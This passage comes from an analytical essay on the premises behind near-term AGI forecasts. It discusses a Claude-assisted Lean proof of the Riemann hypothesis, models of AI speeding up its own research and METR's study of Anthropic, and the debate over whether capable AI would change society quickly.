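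The stronger evidence concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly one half. The zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, for example, and the usual estimate is off by just 38,262. The hypothesis implies a limit on the error in such estimates, however large the numbers become.

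In August an Anthropic team asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* explains that the model soon stopped without a proof but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann said, and Claude raised that proven minimum to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as saying it did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis.

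On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof that he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks each step by applying basic axioms. The kernel is an older and much more literal kind of software than an LLM, so Claude's fluency doesn't affect whether the proof passes.

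The next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
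- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked all 175,187 modules of the code and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, though not every wider version mathematicians have proposed.

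A self-described physics graduate student claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a flaw in the proof, and some AI skeptics with large followings spread the claim. Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, reports that experts think the proof has held up. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is little evidence of whether the proof is right.

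Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complaining that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?" at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that Alpöge didn't fully understand. Alpöge first said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, but later admitted he had padded it as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000.

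### Mathematician, model or proof checker

The proof supports premise 4 only to the extent that Claude supplied the mathematics, and Marcus thinks many people have given Claude too much credit. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that AI could not have done it alone, because it needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it, a symbolic system (Lean) and a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which didn't generalise to much else.

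He is right about the guidance. Alpöge had planned for this problem since he was a student, and he says he steered the work towards the right setting. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But by Alpöge's account, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He credits Claude with the step he expects to astonish mathematicians, a long chain of "theta lifts" that replaces something the classic argument in a related setting relies on. Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof. Alpöge's note describes one, and the Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to the proof's "new ideas". But Alpöge works for Anthropic, and other mathematicians can't say how original the step is until they have digested the proof.

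The August result is a clearer example, because the team only told Claude to try the hypothesis and the model found the related question itself. Sutherland told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that the result showed AI doing interesting research rather than solving specific problems people give it.

Lean's role is harder to judge. A proof checker can verify a proof after it is found, reject bad steps during the search, or supply scores for reinforcement learning. Only the last two uses help a model find a proof. Anthropic says that in August Claude offered to write up its findings, and that it produced the Lean version while Anthropic's mathematicians were examining the result. In that case, Lean seems to have been used mainly to verify a proof already found. Alpöge's announcement says that he and Claude "also formalized" their arguments, which suggests the same, but 17 million lines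 would be hard to write without constant correction from the checker.

The comparison with Deep Blue fails in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a family of general models that also write software and answer questions about law. Marcus's doubt about other fields is better founded. Biology and business have no equivalent of Lean, so a success that depends on automatic checking may not carry over to them.

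A separate dispute concerns Navier-Stokes. Alpöge had been working on that problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI reached its answer by the same approach he and Alpöge had been following. OpenAI says it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which it strongly denies. If the approach came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the result still shows that AI can carry out very hard mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can decide how to approach a problem.

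Human originality is not obsolete either. On the same Friday as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds the proof credible and free of major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

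### What would count against the hybrid view

Marcus says code interpreters and verifiers vindicate his long-held view that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems. But nearly every leading AI system can now use such tools. Critics can fairly say that no result could refute him if he counts successes with tools as confirming this hybrid view and failures as confirming that LLMs are unreliable.

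Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, offer one test of the hybrid view. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with systems that relied on formal proof, including one that worked in Lean. A year later both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores from models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said that its model had used no tools. The hybrid view implies that removing the symbolic component should have lowered the scores, but they rose. Marcus could fairly reply that symbolic checkers may have helped to train those models. But that changes the claim, because if checkers help only during training, AGI itself could still be a pure neural network.

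Work that no program can check would be a harder test of Marcus's view. If a neural network without symbolic parts became reliable at unfamiliar problems in medicine or business, he would be wrong in the sense that matters most to him. His view would gain support if models kept improving at mathematics and code while their judgment elsewhere did not improve. METR's November results, in which models designed evaluations that its staff found useless, fit his view so far, but they are only one round of results and his prediction is about a trend.

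Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are weaker evidence for Marcus's view. The features that raised its score manage what the model remembers and contain no rules for solving the games. Software around the model can therefore matter greatly without being the kind of symbolic reasoning he has in mind.

### If AGI needs a new method

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that AGI could arrive soon even if the skeptics are right that LLMs can't become AGI, because somebody may soon find the missing method. How long that takes depends on how different the method must be from present ones. LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, so on his view it requires an advance about as large as the transformer, which is nine years old. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, would be a bigger step.

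He applies Lindy's Law again and gets a median wait of nine years for a breakthrough as important as the transformer, and 16 years for one as important as deep learning. The law also gives each a 25% chance of arriving within a third of that time, or three years and about five years respectively. By his reckoning, even someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end should see a substantial chance of the missing method arriving by the early 2030s.

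The estimated wait depends on which past advance a skeptic picks for comparison. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967. Someone who thinks AGI needs an equally deep advance would estimate a median wait of 59 years and a 25% chance that it arrives within 20. AGI may also need more than one advance, since the AAAI panel named several gaps. If it needs two, each with an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6%. But the two might well arrive together, because the same research boom would speed up both.

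Alexander thinks the rule is, if anything, too cautious, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems may soon do research too. He also expects little delay between invention and use. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which a new method could use immediately.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives a reason to doubt that AI will find the new method itself. It argues that current AI predicts well within an existing framework but isn't set up to replace that framework with a simpler one. A system trained on 19th-century electrical measurements might have predicted them perfectly, but it would not have found James Clerk Maxwell's four equations, which implied that radio waves exist. The Riemann proof doesn't refute this, because Claude may have contributed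 a new idea but was answering a question that was 167 years old.

Alexander's last argument is that developers have little reason to look for a new method while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while developers try proposals they already have, and then growth from where it stopped. This is the weakest part of the essay, because "a few months" is a guess. By his own dates, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, and developers may not have a good proposal when they need one. Another wait that long is unlikely, since researchers in those decades had far less money and computing power.

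His own forecast is less aggressive than the essay might suggest. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks it could come late partly because AI might need real continual learning and memory, which improvised notes can't replace.

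## Will AI speed up its own development?

Premise 5 is that AI's help with AI research will sustain or raise the rate of progress. If so, the argument could still hold even if present methods or money fall short. METR noted in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that some economic models predict that years of ordinary progress could arrive within months once AI agents automate the research.

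AI already helps the people who build it. The main dispute is whether that help will grow faster than the remaining work gets harder.

### A small model of the feedback loop

Suppose each doubling of AI ability has two effects. It multiplies the speed of AI research by 2^a, because better AI is more help to researchers. It also uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the next doubling takes 2^b times as much research. The next doubling then takes

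2^(b − a)

times as long as the last one.

With a at 0.5 and b at 1, research goes 41% faster but the next doubling requires twice as much of it, so that doubling takes 1.41 times as long. With a at 1.2 and b still at 1, research goes 2.3 times as fast and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The table shows how these small differences add up if the first doubling takes four months.

| a | b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
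|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 times | 45 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.87 times | 15 months | 23 months |

In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 31 months. The "superexponential" curve behind *AI 2027* has the same shape for other reasons, and the model gives the same 10% shortening when a exceeds b by 0.15. Nothing real becomes infinite, so eventually a would have to fall or b rise.

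The table assumes that only AI's help changes the speed of research, but developers also keep adding staff, money and chips. Take b at 1 again. Without AI's help, these additions must double the speed of research during each doubling of ability, or the next doubling will take longer. With a at 0.5, AI supplies a 41% increase, and the additions need to supply only another 41%. If they grow exponentially, they achieve that in half the time, so ability doubles twice as fast. In general, as long as a is smaller than b, AI's help eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

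b / (b − a).

So the values that made progress peter out in the table can also double its pace, as long as the other inputs keep growing. If those inputs stop growing, progress slows again. A loop sustains itself only if a is at least as large as b, but an AI company can speed up a great deal even when a is smaller than b.

### Thorstad's argument about ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth assumptions that its advocates haven't justified. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. He also points to bottlenecks, since a process can't go much faster than its slowest essential part. In the model, b is larger if ideas become harder to find, and a is smaller if there are bottlenecks.

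Computer chips show how strong the first effect can be. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

But ideas can get harder to find without progress slowing down. Chip density kept doubling for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. The 18-fold increase in researchers came over roughly 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before, which puts b at only 0.2. If every doubling had made researchers 15% more productive, Moore's Law could have continued without any extra staff. The figure of 0.2 doesn't carry over to AI, because doubling chip density is not the same as doubling AI ability. But the chip example does show that Thorstad's observation about ideas can't settle the matter without an estimate of a.

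His argument is strongest against people who predict an explosion, because their prediction requires *a* to stay above *b* through many doublings. The forecast that AI will do a year's worth of human work requires fewer than six more doublings of METR's time horizon. If the loop ran for three of those doublings and then stalled, there would be no explosion, but AI would still be able to do a year's worth of work sooner than it would have without the loop.

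METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, described earlier, shows both forces on a small scale. According to The Decoder, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps since May 2024. The AI models had to start from one of the later records, after the easy gains had been made. The project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original.

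### Evidence before November 2026

Until METR's study of Anthropic, most public evidence about AI's effect on AI research came from AI companies' own surveys and output figures, which are hard to interpret. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, it concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

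Anthropic reported a measure of output that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same purpose, the real effect is smaller. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

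### METR's study of Anthropic

METR then spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data, and published its findings on 5 November. It asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computation, staffing and code, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access to their models, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

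The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that the pace has doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but this applies only to well-specified tasks.

Unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi acknowledges that, with only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

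The choice of method matters even more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. A value of 1.1 would barely be an acceleration. The evidence favours a real speed-up at Anthropic, but its size is much less certain than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests, because that interval reflects only one method.

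METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the 80% figure is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. Staff told METR that AI made few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

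Staff gave far higher figures for their own productivity. In informal polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because one person's gain is not the company's. The two figures can still be compatible. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes

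0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time, so the overall pace doubles. Even infinitely fast AI could then raise it only to 2.2 times the original. This is Thorstad's bottleneck in numbers. To go much faster, AI would have to speed up the other 45% as well, which might include waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones to try.

METR had expected diminishing returns to make a marked acceleration unlikely, because a developer would probably need to greatly increase inputs other than training computation to offset them. It saw no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, computation or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this assessment.

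### What Anthropic removed

The full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the dangers METR worries about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding a training technique, but a less convincing one for withholding a measure of how much AI contributes, unless the measure would reveal the technique. Outsiders can't tell whether it would. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy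 irresponsible and contrasts it with OpenAI's publication of success rates for its internal agents.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to appear to be progressing fast. However, METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with the private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

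In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Catching up and spending more

Naam doesn't deny that Anthropic sped up, but he attributes much of its acceleration in the public record to catching up with the leading developers. A company that starts behind can gain quickly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, and it will slow down again once it reaches the front. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models also fits the catch-up explanation.

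Catching up and AI assistance could both explain the fast progress, though, because Anthropic may have caught up partly by using Claude. Having been behind explains why Anthropic had room to progress quickly, but not which inputs produced that progress.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano looked at those inputs. According to Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training computation. Anthropic could still have hired more researchers, bought more data or run more experiments.

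Part of the disagreement may come from how people classify the same spending. Suppose Anthropic pays for a lot of computation to run Claude as a research assistant. An economist could correctly count that as higher spending, and METR could correctly count the resulting gain as AI's contribution. For the feedback loop, the gain belongs in a if a better model would have achieved more with the same budget. If the company only ran more copies of the same model, the gain came from spending and will last only as long as spending keeps growing.

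### How strong the loop would have to be

In a September 2026 essay, Naam argued that the feedback loop in AI development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that same month that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

The small model allows a rough comparison of these claims with METR's results. The next table shows this for three values from METR's plausible range, assuming each time that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration and that the pace has settled, so that b / (b − a) applies.

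| Acceleration since October 2025 | Pace without AI's help | Boost from AI | a as a share of b | Increase in a needed to reach b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.23 times | 18% | 5.4-fold |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.67 times | 40% | 2.5-fold |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.14 times | 53% | 1.9-fold |

On these assumptions, a is below b in every row, which agrees with Cunningham and colleagues. If Naam's "stronger" refers to the size of a compared with b, his estimate fits only the lowest row of METR's range. METR's central figure implies that the loop is much closer to sustaining itself than Naam thought in September, but still well short of doing so.

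The calculation assumes that the pace has settled, which could easily be wrong. AI's contribution has been growing for only about a year, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. If the pace is still rising, a is larger than the table suggests and might already exceed b. The 80% figure could also be too high, in which case a is smaller. The calculation therefore shows only that a doubled pace is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding, not that they are right.

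### How proponents read the study

Many proponents took the study as a reason to shorten their forecasts. Zvi, who had extrapolated to full recursive self-improvement within a year, changed his only slightly because he had already expected such a result. He was surprised that others, including METR's own team, were surprised. He cites Ryan Greenblatt's forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings meant that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

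Zvi also thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That is possible, since METR found the redacted material more informative. But informative evidence need not all support the same conclusion, and METR described much of it as open to several interpretations. Readers who can't see it have little reason to change their views much either way.

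Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts have the same problems as extrapolating METR's time horizon. The last tasks left to people may be the hardest to automate, and the share of research that AI leads does not measure how fast the research goes.

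His forecast exposes a weakness in the small model, which treats *a* as fixed. As long as people do 45% of the work at their old speed, better AI can't help much beyond a certain point. If AI took over that part too, this limit would disappear and *a* could rise sharply. Proponents can therefore accept that the loop is too weak today and still expect it to become strong enough near full automation. A skeptic can reply that experiments would still need chips, and that a research team of any size has to wait for results. METR's study is little help here because it covered a company where AI mostly assisted people.

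### Which skeptical claims the study weakened

The study makes it much harder to argue that AI has made Anthropic's staff feel more productive and write more code without making its models improve any faster. A skeptic could reasonably have said this about these companies before the study. METR measured faster progress and had the internal figures it needed to rule out an obvious alternative explanation, that training computation was growing faster. The finding that most of the gain came from AI is weaker, because outsiders can't retrace it and because the analysis by Imas and Garicano leaves open how much AI contributed.

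The study also counts against a general "complexity brake" of the kind Paul Allen described, at least in the short run. If each advance had made the next so much harder that progress was already slowing, Anthropic's index should not have risen nearly twice as fast in the past year. The study is less of a problem for Thorstad's argument, which requires ideas to get harder to find faster than AI's help grows. That could be true even of a company that is temporarily speeding up.

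METR's result does not address Daron Acemoglu's objection that AI learns poorly where there is no good information about the desired outcome, because it covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. It is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to messier work, so the study adds nothing to the case for premise 3. It also does not show that AI can choose a good research direction, since people at Anthropic still make most of those choices.

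New data could distinguish between the remaining explanations fairly soon. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its pace should fall back towards its rivals' pace. If AI's help is real but weaker than the growing difficulty, the pace should settle at a higher level and then drop when spending grows more slowly. Only a loop in which a exceeds b would keep shortening the doubling times while staff, money and chips stayed the same. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which would help most if it gave each input's contribution separately.

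## Would capable AI change society quickly?

Premise 6 is the claim that AGI would transform society soon after it arrived. Its best-known critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, even though they accept that its capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They think their argument would apply even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up".

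They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy eventually. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics". They dispute how fast AI will change society more than how much.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as LLMs. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of adoption, which may require firms to reorganise and societies to change their norms and laws. METR's chart concerns the first stage. The economic benefits depend on the other three, and Narayanan and Kapoor think each has its own speed limit.

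Safety concerns limit how fast AI applications reach hospitals, courts and roads. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Mistakes like this are harder to spot in complex models. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Regulations such as the US rules on medical devices and the EU's AI Act add to the caution.

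Developers also learn more slowly when errors can do serious damage. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because nobody could safely scale up practice on real roads.

Much of what an organisation knows has never been written down, so a model can't learn it by reading. Developers may therefore have to repeat the learning process in each industry and, for complex tasks, in each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much one firm's experience can help another.

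The slowest stage is reorganisation, and the standard example is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced steam engines with electric power but kept the old layout. The gains came after they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Nearly 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first power station and a visible effect on productivity.

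Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. A widely reported study found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But most of those adults used AI rarely. The study estimated that AI was used in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, using AI in every working hour would have raised output by only about a quarter, and any larger gain would require better AI or reorganised work.

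### Why exam scores don't predict economic effects

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very little evidence that it can practise law, because the exam rewards knowledge of the subject, which LLMs are good at retrieving. It is easy to check whether a model has sorted a legal request into the right category. Reasonable lawyers disagree about how to write a court filing, but automating filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in other professions too, tasks that are easier to score tend to be less like the work that defines the profession.

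Skeptics prefer studies in which professionals do realistic work with and without an AI system. In these studies, the benefits are usually modest, and AI more often assists people than replaces them.

This part of the argument overlaps with premise 3, but another part would hold even if benchmarks were perfect. When machines make something cheap, its value falls, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. If AGI is defined as a system that can perform every economically valuable task, then what counts as AGI keeps changing, because automation changes which tasks are valuable. This argument describes past automation well, but it depends on people still doing something better than machines, and a sufficiently general AI might leave no such work.

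### The reply from the *AI 2027* forecasters

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by the *AI 2027* forecasters and Scott Alexander, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Sepsis tools spread slowly because a hospital had to buy one, connect it to its systems and train its doctors, but chatbots require none of these steps. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a figure that Alexander, himself a doctor, finds plausible. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a third, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

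They attribute this speed to AI's generality. Lawyers can consult a chatbot much as they would a paralegal, so AI requires less adaptation than earlier technologies did. They think AI can also help with its own adoption. They acknowledge that factories are a bigger barrier, since someone has to build robots and refit the buildings, but they expect AI to help with both the engineering and the bureaucracy.

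These figures mostly count people who have used AI, so someone who asked one question may count as much as someone who uses it all day. The forecasters reply that time spent is a poor measure of importance. They point out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. That is a fair objection to counting hours, but informal use by doctors doesn't show that hospitals have reorganised, and most of the gain from electricity came from reorganisation.

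The forecasters note that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If AI needs decades, they argue, that is because it uses data inefficiently, and they expect this to improve. Their argument weakens the claim that learning from the real world must be slow, but it has less effect on limits that don't come from learning. For example, a drug trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however efficiently an AI learns from the results.

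Their most important argument is that AI can speed up AI research without first spreading through the rest of society. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can put each new one to work at once. A feedback loop could produce superintelligence while hospitals were still negotiating software contracts, and the superintelligence could then help remove obstacles to adoption elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor had already responded to this kind of argument: they say both benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, so what happens inside a laboratory matters much less until the AI leaves it. Whether superintelligence could remove the obstacles depends on how strong the feedback loop is, which is the subject of premise 5.

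### The joint statement

In November 2025 the two groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, listing 11 points on which they agreed. The article grew out of a July workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft.

The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. This is a much stricter standard than being able to do most office jobs.

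| Subject | What both groups accept | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology and spreads gradually | The forecasters think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade | Life would not be normal at all | The forecasters think it more likely than not; Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon |
| Benchmarks | AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing ones within a few years | How far high scores are from usefulness in real jobs |
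| Simple errands | In 2029 AI might still fail to book a flight reliably | The forecasters expect a fix, probably within ten years; Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
| Overall importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Making AI act on human values | Nobody has solved this, so people need other safeguards too | Whether those safeguards would work on strong AGI |
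| AI that improves AI | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would lead to one or meet outside limits |

Both groups also oppose giving AI autonomous control of critical systems. They want more transparency and independent auditing, and governments with the expertise to follow the industry. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

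The forecasters concede more than their reputation suggests. They agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 the world would probably still look much as it did when they wrote. Their median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also contrasted a technology's abilities with "the time it takes for those capabilities to diffuse into the world", as quoted in Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). He thinks AI's economic impact could be much greater than it is now even if the models stopped improving.

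Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They reconcile this with their claim that faster progress in methods wouldn't matter by treating AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings. On their account, no company can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because building it requires real-world feedback, which comes slowly.

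So the two groups disagree less about premise 6 than they seem to. Their main dispute is whether a laboratory can produce strong AGI on its own, which belongs to premises 4 and 5. A skeptic who grants that strong AGI will be in use by 2030 can't cite Narayanan and Kapoor to argue that society would then take decades to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much more useful to skeptics when AGI is defined more loosely. For example, Alexander's version, an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, could exist for years before firms worked out how to use it.

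### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In July 2026 Narayanan restated the framework in a keynote at a machine-learning conference, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He now divides the later part of the process into early adoption, in which people try out ways of using a product, and adaptation, in which they restructure their work around it. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

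He also said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This is more cautious than the 2025 essay, although he had already conceded by the time of the joint statement that his thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeded. He doesn't expect self-improvement to put everyone out of work. He distinguishes between self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can do most paid work, and superintelligence, and argues that achieving one doesn't automatically bring the others. For example, a superintelligence might propose a cure for cancer, but testing a treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

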